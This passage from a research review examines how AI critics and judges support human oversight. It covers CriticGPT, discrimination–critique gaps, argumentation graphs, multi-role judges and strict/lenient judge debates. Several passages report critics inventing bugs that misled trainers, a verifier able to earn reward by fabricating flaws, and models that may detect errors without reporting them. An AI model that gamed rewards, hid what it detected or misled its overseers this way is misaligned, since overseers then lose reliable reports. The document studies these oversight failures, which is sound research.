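One measure of quality is how often people prefer the kept answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect choice between two answers scores 75%, because half the time the comparison is with the rejected answer, which loses, and half the time it is with the kept answer itself, which counts as a tie. If, for example, discrimination scores 65% and critique scores 58%, the GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 8 points and the CD gap is 7 points.

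A positive GD gap means the model can tell when its own answers are poor. A positive GC gap means people could improve on the model's ordinary answers by reading its critiques. If the GC gap were negative, training the model to avoid criticism could favour answers that only look good, because the critic would fail to explain their flaws.

The CD gap is the most relevant to separating critic from judge. When it is positive, the model is better at ranking answers than at explaining its ranking, so a judge who reads only the critiques misses information that the model has. Using the model's ranking directly would recover that information, but the critic would then be giving the verdict, and the judge would have no explanation to check.

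Saunders and colleagues found positive GD and GC gaps except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle about assigning true or false values to satisfy a logical formula. It was negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, larger models wrote better critiques, but their CD gap was no smaller.

The measurement favors critique because the model can propose a doubtful fault and leave the person to reject it if it is false, while the discriminator gets no such help. This may explain the negative gaps on the easier tasks. The positive gap on summaries is harder to dismiss because it appeared despite this advantage. Showing the person eight critiques instead of one raised the critique score, but it still seemed to fall short of the discrimination score.

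The gap can be positive even when the model has found no specific fault to mention. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor makes more mistakes. It would then rank summaries well without identifying any mistake in them.

The researchers also tested the critiques without a human evaluator. They had the model write several critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score among them to measure how flawed the summary was. This method was worse at telling honest summaries from misleading ones than asking the model directly whether a summary was flawed, and generating more critiques seemed unlikely to close the gap. The result is evidence against a simple two-step debate on this task, although the helpfulness score may have favoured small, obvious complaints over serious ones.

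McAleese and colleagues returned to the gap two years later, using code containing bugs that people had planted. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether a person had altered the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still identified the planted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can identify faults that a trained classifier misses, so the classifier's score does not reliably measure all the faults a model could identify. They left measuring the size of the gap to future work.

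More recent research has looked inside models for signs that they detect errors without reporting them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reach the right answer after researchers insert an error into their written reasoning, and that their internal activity differs measurably between runs with and without such an error. After natural errors, the models reached the right answer at most 1.9% of the time. This low figure makes it doubtful that findings about inserted errors apply to natural ones, but it doesn't prove that natural errors go undetected, because a model may detect an error and still fail to recover from it.

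### CriticGPT

The 2024 study depended heavily on planted errors. Its critic, CriticGPT, reads a programming question and an answer, quotes passages of the answer and comments on each. In one example, a function should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", and the code checks whether the file's path starts with that text. CriticGPT correctly points out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, but it overstates the seriousness of other points in the same critique.

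McAleese and colleagues used two kinds of bugs, inserted and natural. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They were asked to make the bugs subtle enough that an existing critic would miss them in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from real ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. These were typically less severe and easier to find, as one would expect of bugs that a person had already found.

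Contractors compared several critiques of the same code and rated each from 1 to 7. They also recorded whether a critique caught the known bug, missed other serious problems, made trivial complaints or reported a bug that did not exist. OpenAI then used the overall ratings to train the critic by RLHF, so the critic was rewarded according to how highly a reward model predicted people would rate its critiques, not according to whether a judge reached the right verdict.

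The inserted bug made these ratings more reliable because the rater knew of at least one real fault in advance and could check whether a critique had missed it. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. However, the critic trained with reinforcement learning came to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

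On code with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone 60% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.

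The 60% figure comes from the contractors' comparisons of critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes it as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it. A better critique does not necessarily lead to a better verdict. McAleese and colleagues report two experiments that come closer to testing verdicts.

In one experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time. The critic both selected the answers for review and argued against them, so the higher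 rate could come from finding bad answers, persuading the reviewers, or both.

The other experiment was McAleese and colleagues' only direct measurement of human verdicts against known answers. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues used an early critic, and they suspect it was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt.

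Neither OpenAI study trained a new proposer on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Missed faults and invented ones

CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working alone. They filtered its criticism by frequently deleting its comments, and less often added their own. This filtering was imperfect, and OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

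A critic that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. It makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the answer, generates four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

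r + λ × h,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique quotes three passages and has a score of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.7. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.3 and 1.2, and the shorter critique wins. With λ = 0.2 they are 1.6 and 1.7, and the longer one wins.

The search makes a scorer part of the critic again. The reward model scores critiques, but predicting how people will rate a critique involves estimating whether the alleged bug is real, which is a judgment about the answer. The reward model also learned from contractors in the same pool as the people the critic was meant to advise. If a type of false accusation usually convinces these contractors, it can earn a high score, and choosing the best of 28 candidates then favours it. McAleese and colleagues did not measure how often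 this happened. The person still makes the final decision, but sees only the critique that the scorer selected.

They also did not know which value of λ would be best for training. Testing each setting would have required a separate set of human ratings and a separately trained model, which was too expensive. OpenAI did choose a tradeoff for a later code reviewer, which served a different purpose. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms to keep developers' trust, and its own developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

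Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that this reviewer examines every change proposed to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, so proposer and critic again share weights. Favourable reactions and code changes suggest developers find the comments useful, but they cannot reveal bugs that both the reviewer and the developer missed. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

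Other researchers now check each alleged flaw separately from the verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained to predict experts' scores for mathematical proofs. When a proof was flawed, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers added a second model to check whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. *RealCritic* (2025) similarly objects to a benchmark that rated a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells its checking model to compare the verifier's claims with the proof and with experts' notes on the proof's errors, rather than grade the proof again.

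CriticGPT's quotations show where the alleged bug is, but not that it exists. A failing test or a counterexample would supply the witness that *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* requires.

### A weak critic for a strong proposer

A critic may be weaker than the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that suggesting how to revise an answer is easier than judging it. In the paper, a weak model reads a stronger model's answer and writes a critique, which may be as general as a reminder to check a missing condition. The stronger model then revises its answer.

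They first tested this without training, on science questions (GPQA Diamond), instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) and competition mathematics (AIME). In the columns for 16 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

| Test | Strong model alone, 1 attempt | With weak critic, 1 attempt | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With weak critic, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
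| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With one attempt, the gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The figures for 16 attempts also depend on a judge being able to pick out the correct answer afterwards.

Some of the improvement probably comes from letting the strong model try again. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, although Saunders and colleagues had done so in 2022 and found that it competed strongly with revision using one. Another comparison by Jin and colleagues also suggests this. They deliberately reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find them. On IFEval, the strong model still solved 88.0% within 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% alone. On GPQA Diamond, reusing such critiques removed the whole gain,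 so the content of the critique clearly mattered there.

Jin and colleagues keep a critique for training only if the strong model's revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. They then train the strong model to give, at each point in its original answer, the next-word probabilities it would give if it could see the critique. After training, the model should behave as if it had received the advice. They repeat the cycle with new answers and critiques.

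The weak critic never gives a score or a verdict, and no reward changes its weights, so in that respect the roles are well separated. But the first check requires knowing which revised answers are correct. Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to cases without reliable labels, yet in those cases someone would have to judge the revised answers before the filter could work.

On IFEval, the strong model's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level at the end of training. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last of ten epochs. Jin and colleagues report the peak as the result, which overstates the gain because they used the same questions to find the peak. They also did not train a comparison model on the filtered answers without the critiques, so it is unknown how much the critiques contributed to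 these gains.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares critique-based training with standard reinforcement learning. A weaker model used critiques to rewrite answers, and a stronger model learned from the rewrites. The stronger model averaged 65.6%, against 63.8% with standard reinforcement learning, a gain of less than two points even though the critiques contained the correct answer.

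## Criticising an argument without giving it a score

CriticGPT wrote its criticism in prose, but a reward model scored the critiques to select which one a person would read. One way to keep scores out is to have the critic examine only how the parts of an argument support one another, without judging whether the conclusion is true. This structural critique works only to the extent that an argument's structure is independent of the truth of its conclusion.

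### Validity and truth

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The argument for the wrong count in the earlier example becomes valid once the proposer states its hidden assumption, that no number is divisible by both 2 and 5. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 50 are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5, so if none is divisible by both, 70 are divisible by 2 or 5. The assumption is false, so the count is still wrong, but a critic confined to structure cannot object because the conclusion follows from the premises.

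A proposer can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose another proposer adds 50 and 20, notices that 10 is divisible by both 2 and 5, and so subtracts 10. The answer, 60, is correct only by luck, because the proposer should have subtracted the count of multiples of 10, which also happens to be 10. For the numbers from 1 to 200, the same method gives 130 instead of the correct 120.

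A structural critic is right to object to that last step, but a judge would be wrong to conclude from the objection that 60 is incorrect. The solution should pass if training rewards correct answers and fail if training rewards sound reasoning. An advantage of structural critique is that the critic does not need to know which of these training rewards. The disadvantage is that someone else must check the premises. The critic also still has to judge whether the step follows, and can be wrong about that.

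### From objections to a result

In arguments about hard questions, the proposer usually replies to the first objection and the critic answers the reply, so the judge needs a way to get from these exchanges to a result. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a mechanical method. He ignored the arguments' content and recorded only which argument attacks which, in an attack graph with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

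A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. The most cautious of Dung's rules starts from the empty set, adds every argument that the set defends, and repeats until nothing changes. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) writes this as

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ),

where Γ(S) contains all the arguments that S defends. The set where the process stops is the grounded extension, and every graph has exactly one.

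Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, gives a small example about a man called Ralph:

- a: Ralph is going fishing, because it is Sunday.
- b: He is not, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents.
- c: He can't visit them, because it is a leap year and they are away on holiday.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so c enters the set at the first step. a enters at the second step because c attacks its only attacker, and the set then stops growing. Caminada labels a and c "in" and b "out" without rating how convincing any of the three arguments is.

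We can now add a fourth argument, d, that a neighbour saw the parents at home this morning. c and d can't both be right, so they attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the empty set defends none of them. The process therefore stops without accepting any argument, and all four are undecided.

A bolder rule selects the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and can defend themselves, which Dung called preferred extensions. There are two here. One contains a and c, so Ralph goes fishing, and the other contains b and d, so he does not. The rule provides no way to choose between them. Somebody has to weigh c against d, which means asking whether the parents are at home, and the graph doesn't contain that information.

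In some graphs, even the bolder rule accepts nothing. In another of Caminada's examples, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says the same of Elmo, and Elmo says it of Bert. Accepting any one of the three arguments would be inconsistent.

*Rashomon Memory* (2026) applies the cautious rule to an AI agent's memory. Several perspectives on the same events each propose what to retrieve and criticise one another's proposals. The grounded extension then determines the outcome. If it contains every proposal, the system combines them, and if it contains only some, the system selects those. The method cleanly separates criticism from decision, but when all the proposals attack one another, the extension is empty and every proposal stays undecided.

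One way around the deadlock is to give each argument a strength. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) extract arguments from the text of a debate, together with the attacks and supports between them, and give each argument an initial strength based on how plausible it is in the context of the debate. Fixed formulas then calculate final strengths by passing the effects of support and attack through the graph. This can separate c from d, but only because someone has already scored them. The formulas make clear how the scores combine, but they don't test whether the initial scores were right.

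### Who draws the arrows

Dung's approach takes both the arguments and the relations between them as already specified, which *AMELIA* (2025), a paper on training language models to analyse arguments, describes as a key limitation. In a debate between models, somebody has to build the graph by reading the text and deciding whether one statement really attacks another.

The first solution to the counting problem did not say whether 100 was included, and a critic could add this omission to the graph as an attack on the answer. The complaint is true, but it would be harmless against the corrected solution, because 100 is included and the answer of 60 is right. If nobody replied to it, the cautious rule would still reject the correct answer. Whoever keeps the complaint out of the graph needs a view on whether the answer is right, just as a critic does when choosing which fault to report.

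Dung's first example shows how much the outcome depends on unexamined attacks. Two people whose countries are at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. One says the other's government refuses to recognise his, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other's government a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing in the graph attacks this remark, so the first speaker wins, although nobody has checked the accusation. If the second speaker made the same accusation in return, the first speaker's original argument would fall.

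Dung summed up the principle with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", which describes acceptability well when both sides have said everything relevant. In a protocol with a fixed number of turns, however, the rule favours whoever speaks last, and a critic can win by raising more objections than the proposer has turns to answer. Requiring a witness for each objection, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* does, would limit this, but the verifier who checks the witness then makes the judgments that were left out of the graph.

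### Labelling the replies

A model can also follow an exchange without deciding who won it. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, used such an audit on a system that generates biological hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a chain of causes that might explain an unexpected experimental finding. A critic challenges the hypothesis and the proposer responds. Afterwards, a separate model splits each critique into individual demands and gives each demand one of four labels:

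- *Answered*: the reply takes up the demand and gives a reason, evidence or a stated ground for refusing it.
- *Conceded*: the reply withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim.
- *Partial*: the reply takes up the demand but leaves some of it unmet.
- *Dropped*: the reply does not take it up at all.

The auditor's instructions forbid it from judging whether either side is scientifically right, whether the mechanism is plausible or how well anyone writes. In exchanges from four research problems, it found 332 demands. It labelled 61% of them as conceded by the proposer, 27% as answered, 9% as partly addressed and 3% as dropped. Byun and colleagues did not compare these labels with labels from people.

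Of the methods in this section, the audit comes closest to criticism without a verdict. A judge short of time could use it to find the demands that a proposer ignored. But a bad reason counts as an answer, and a proposer that concedes every objection, including the mistaken ones, meets every demand. Combining the audit with Dung's rule would make this worse. If each "answered" label became an attack on the objection, any reply would be enough to defend the proposer's claim. Rewarding a proposer for these labels would therefore teach it to answer or concede every objection, regardless of merit.

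Another experiment by Byun and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that all those concessions were improvements. They kept the opening hypotheses fixed and reran the rest of the process several times with no critique, with one round of critique and with up to five rounds. A model then judged whether matching hypotheses from different runs described the same mechanism. They always did without critique, but after one round, 58 to 76% of the pairs described different mechanisms, depending on the problem. Going from one round to five made almost no further difference.

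Their averages imply that two runs with one round of critique differed from each other about two times in three, roughly as often as either differed from a run without critique. A critic that reliably found the same faults should have pushed the runs in similar directions. The scatter could also mean that several explanations were equally good, and there were no experimental results to show which mechanism was right. The critic changed a great deal, but this experiment cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

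Even on the narrow question of whether two hypotheses share a mechanism, the model's answers depended on how Byun and colleagues asked. When they replaced only the first cause in a hypothesis, which under their definition makes a different mechanism, the model recognised the difference in 38% of cases with no written criteria, 83% with their usual criteria and 96% when it had to compare the hypotheses part by part. When they replaced a middle step instead, it called the mechanisms different in only 13% of cases under the usual criteria. Comparing the structure of hypotheses doesn't require judging whether they are true, but someone still has to decide which parts of the structure matter.

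### Examining each reason, then adding up

CRIT (Critical Reading Inquisitive Template) critiques the structure of an argument and then scores it. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (2023) presents it as a template that a model uses to evaluate research papers, opinion pieces and news articles, returning a single number with justifications. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) describes the steps. The model identifies the document's conclusion and the reasons offered for it, then tests whether each reason supports the conclusion. If a reason is itself a claim that needs support, the model looks for its source and applies the same procedure there. It also looks for and evaluates rival reasons that the document left out. Finally, it combines scores for validity and credibility into one number.

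Most of these steps would be just as useful without the number, and combining the scores can hide their results. In the argument that ended in 70, two of the three premises are true and one is false. If each true premise scored 1 and each false one 0, averaging the scores would give the argument 0.67, although its answer is wrong. Multiplying them would give 0, which is right for an argument that needs all its premises. But multiplication would be wrong for a case built from independent pieces of evidence, where one bad piece should only weaken the whole. Choosing a formula therefore involves an assumption about the argument's structure, and using one formula for all documents assumes that they all have the same structure.

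Chang and Chang propose TRACE, a standard format for recording an argument, the tests a system applied to it and the resulting verdict. Each record keeps several scores rather than one and lists the requirements the argument failed, so a fatal fault stays visible even when other scores are high. Chang and Chang say that the scores measure compliance with a stated policy and that no single objective measure of reasoning quality exists.

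TRACE also separates the verdict from the power to act on it. A program that reads a record has to decide what to do, and when more is at stake it can decline to act on a claim marked as accepted in the record. This keeps a scoring critic from making the final decision, but it requires another decision-maker after the critic. Chang and Chang describe a test of the whole arrangement but leave running it to future work.

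### A judge in four parts

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a different arrangement, dividing the judge's own work. Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and another judges whether the results improve. One judge, which rated directories of code from 1 to 5, was too lenient. It gave a 4 for robustness to a service that would eventually crash because it kept reserving memory without releasing it. A human expert gave the service a 1. In another case, the judge noticed code that silently discarded every error and praised it as defensive.

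That second mistake is hard to fix by asking the judge to look more carefully, because it had seen the fault and taken it for a strength. Wahi's explanation is that a single judge gathers the facts, makes the case for the code, makes the case against it and decides, all in one pass, so the two cases never really meet. The proposal gives each job to a separate role:

- The examiner lists facts, such as which resources the code acquires and whether it releases them. It may not score the code or describe its quality.
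- The advocate argues for the highest score that the examiner's record supports.
- The challenger argues the opposite and looks for specific serious faults.
- The adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the record, weighs both cases and writes its reasons before its scores.

The challenger's findings have fixed consequences. A verified leak of a critical resource limits the robustness score to 2. The overall score may not be higher than any individual score of 3 or below, so the leak also limits the overall score to 2, however good the advocate's case is. The challenger decides whether a fault is present, but whoever wrote the limits decided in advance how much it matters.

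In most of the protocols described so far, the critic names a fault and the judge decides how serious it is. Here the seriousness is fixed, which protects the result from a lenient judge or a persuasive advocate. But a wrongly verified fault would therefore do more damage, and the adjudicator that verifies the faults is also a language model. Fixed limits are also crude, since the same leak matters less in a script that runs for a second than in a server that runs for months.

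Wahi never ran the four-role judge and makes no claim about its performance. The evidence offered for it comes from six attempts to bring a single judge closer to reference scores for 54 directories:

| Attempt | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original criteria) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
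| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the output helped and that rewriting the criteria didn't. The difference is small, since 51.9% of 54 directories is 28 exact matches, compared with 25 for the original judge and 23 in the attempt just before. Each figure comes from one run, all the models belonged to one family, and a model calibrated on human scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the better order depends on the judge, since their weaker judge did best with the verdict first.

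The table is also less favourable to the challenger than Wahi suggests. Wahi groups the challenger's limits with the kind of change that worked, but attempts 3 and 5 both added score limits for known faults, and neither increased the number of exact matches. Those limits were instructions that the judge could ignore. Limits enforced by a program might do better, but nobody has shown this so far.

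Wahi did use separate roles in the prompt-rewriting system itself. A critic diagnosed failures but was not allowed to suggest new wording, an optimiser wrote the changes, and another model, called the Teacher, graded them. The Teacher could reject a change but couldn't write or apply one. In about fifty rounds, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six of these cases, the Teacher had approved a change that then made results worse, once cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The checks caught those six by running the system and measuring the results, so separating the roles had not made the Teacher's judgment reliable. Wahi did not run a version with the roles combined, so the benefit of separating them has not been measured.

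### Strict judges, lenient judges and hidden scores

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models take on critical and favourable roles while also giving scores. The models rated 600 Korean essays on three criteria and 700 summaries of English news articles on four, using a scale of 1 to 5. The reference score was the average of the scores from two human raters for each essay and three for each summary. The six models that served as judges were small or old by the standards of 2026, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4o-mini and a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

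The main protocol paired a strict judge with a lenient one, normally the same model under different prompts. For the essays, the strict judge was prompted to assume that the text had flaws and to give it 3 or less unless there was specific evidence of merit. The lenient judge was prompted to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. Each judge scored the text alone, then read the other's score and reasons and could revise its own, four times in all. The result was the average of their last scores.

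Song and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They tested a single judge with no special role, the strict judge alone, and the lenient judge alone. They also had two judges with identical neutral prompts discuss the text. Finally, they repeated the discussion between the strict and lenient judges with all numbers hidden, so that each judge saw only the other's reasons.

The table gives averages over the six models. Error is the root mean square distance from the human scores, which counts large misses more heavily. Rank agreement is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the judge ranks the texts in the same order as the human raters and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

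| Protocol | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Essays: rank agreement | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | | | 4.29 | | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.23 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
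| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Strict and lenient | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Strict and lenient, numbers hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 3.67 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The single judge came closer to the human ratings than any of the discussions, on both measures and both tasks. The lenient judge alone had an even smaller error, but it ranked the texts less well. Song and colleagues suspect its error was smaller only because the human raters were generous. A judge that adds a little to every score will come closer to generous raters' scores without getting any better at telling good texts from bad ones.

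The strict prompt pulled scores down, and discussion with a lenient judge did not cancel this. On the essays, the two judges' separate scores averaged about 3.15, but the discussion ended at 2.90. On the summaries, the average was about 3.95 and the discussion ended at 3.83. Song and colleagues call this the dominance of the strict stance and treat it as their central finding.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of that dominance. Under the prompts for the essay discussions, the strict judge was allowed to raise a score it had set too harshly, whereas the lenient judge had to lower any score it had given without evidence. For the summaries, the instructions to raise and lower scores were more evenly matched, and the extra drop was about half as large.

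Song and colleagues also report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. They measured this effect as each judge's distance from the average human score, so the lenient judge looks neutral because the human raters were generous. Compared with the single judge, the lenient prompt raised the summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.26. On the essays, the strict prompt did have the larger effect, at 0.61 points compared with 0.23 for the lenient prompt.

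Hiding the scores tested for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. If anchoring had caused the problem, hiding them should have brought the results closer to the human ratings, but the error grew. The remaining gap between the two judges also roughly doubled on the essays, from 0.18 to 0.39 points, and tripled on the summaries, because the judges had been using each other's scores to reach agreement.

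This result does not show that critics should share their scores. Both judges still scored every text and only hid the numbers from each other, and the strict judge still expected flaws when it gave its reasons. No version of the experiment included a critic that wrote objections without giving a score.

The effect of discussion over time is also only partly known. Song and colleagues gave every discussion the same number of rounds, so they did not compare short discussions with long ones. They did track scores between rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's average on the essays fell from 3.08 to 2.45, further from the human average of 3.49. With the smaller Qwen model, the strict and lenient judges began one point apart and almost agreed after one exchange, but on a score that was too low, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

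Song and colleagues blame most of the damage on the strict and lenient roles rather than on the discussion itself. This fits the errors, since two neutral judges had almost as little error as one on the summaries and only somewhat more on the essays. It fits the rankings less well, because the strict judge alone ranked the texts about as well as the single judge did. On the essays, most of the loss in rank agreement appeared when two neutral judges talked to each other, and the roles added a smaller loss.

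For training, how a judge ranks answers often matters more than how high or low it scores them. In the preference formula from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, subtracting half a point from both clips' scores doesn't change the predicted choice. A judge that is equally harsh to every answer would therefore do little harm there, but one that ranks the answers wrongly would teach the model the wrong preferences.

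The results behind these averages also varied widely between models. With strict and lenient roles, GPT-4o-mini's error on the essays more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.21, while the largest Gemma model's stayed at 0.53. On both tasks, the larger Qwen model did better with two neutral judges than with one. Even so, the strict and lenient discussion made results worse overall, and too consistently to be chance.

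Song and colleagues also gave the two roles to different models, but this did not remove the effect of the instructions. None of the four pairings did better than the best single judge, and the error could depend heavily on which model played the strict role. With the largest Gemma model as the strict judge and the smaller Qwen model as the lenient one, the error on the essays was 0.75. With the roles swapped, it was 1.14.

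### Biases in panels of judges

Discussion can also amplify biases that a judge has even when it isn't prompted to be strict. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) compared two ways of combining model judges. In one, the judges debate and revise their verdicts. In the other, another model, the meta-judge, reads the judges' evaluations and produces the final one. The study tracked four biases, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow a supposed majority opinion.

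Debate sharply amplified the biases after the first exchange, and later rounds did not undo the increase. Meta-judging was more resistant to them. Adding a judge corrected for bias helped in the debates but made less difference to the meta-judge. These results, like the fall in Song and colleagues' scores, suggest that a judge is easier to mislead while it is also taking part in the argument. A meta-judge may still be biased, and it may share the judges' preferences, for instance for text like its own.

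### Ratings and checkable claims

An essay has no correct score. When the strict judge gave an essay 2 and the human raters gave it 4, the judge may have found real flaws that the raters forgave. Calling the difference an error only means that the judge did not predict the raters' score. By contrast, someone can check a claim that a program crashes on a certain input by running the program, so a strict critic that reports an imaginary crash gets caught. Song and colleagues point out that the evidence for debate among models comes mostly from tasks with answers that are easier to verify, such as factual questions and mathematics.

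*Beyond Consensus* also lacks the separate judge that debate depends on. Its two critics are also the judges, and the result is the average of their scores. In the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters never vote and don't have to agree. The *Beyond Consensus* experiment is therefore good evidence against having one model both look for faults and set the score while it negotiates with another, but much weaker evidence about a critic whose objections go to a judge outside the argument.

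One finding probably does carry over to checkable claims. The strict prompt lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so it made the judge harsher without making it better at telling good texts from bad. If a judge accepts every answer that scores above 3, taking 0.6 points from every score has the same effect as raising the pass mark to 3.6. The judge will accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more serious error in training, so a harsher judge could look like an improvement if only those errors were counted. To show that a critic helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, an experiment has to compare the judge and critic together with the same judge using a higher pass mark and no critic.

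## How a judge uses a critique

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human judges, and neither helped the judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better in later experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. In this setting, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

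A judge who can't see the passage can gain just from hearing the debaters quote it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included mathematics, coding and logic problems, where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone.

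Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge that can already see everything. They found that it depends on how good the critic is and how the judge uses the critique.

### Five pairs of models

In each pair, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The code task had 976 competitive programming problems, and a program was correct if it passed hidden tests. The logic task was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid.

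The critic read the proposer's answer, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. The proposer and critic then argued for two rounds. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended the same kind of answer for two rounds without a critic. The last column of the table shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
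|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the changes in the bottom two are not. The experiment could have missed an improvement of 3 to 5 points, so those two null results rule out only large gains.

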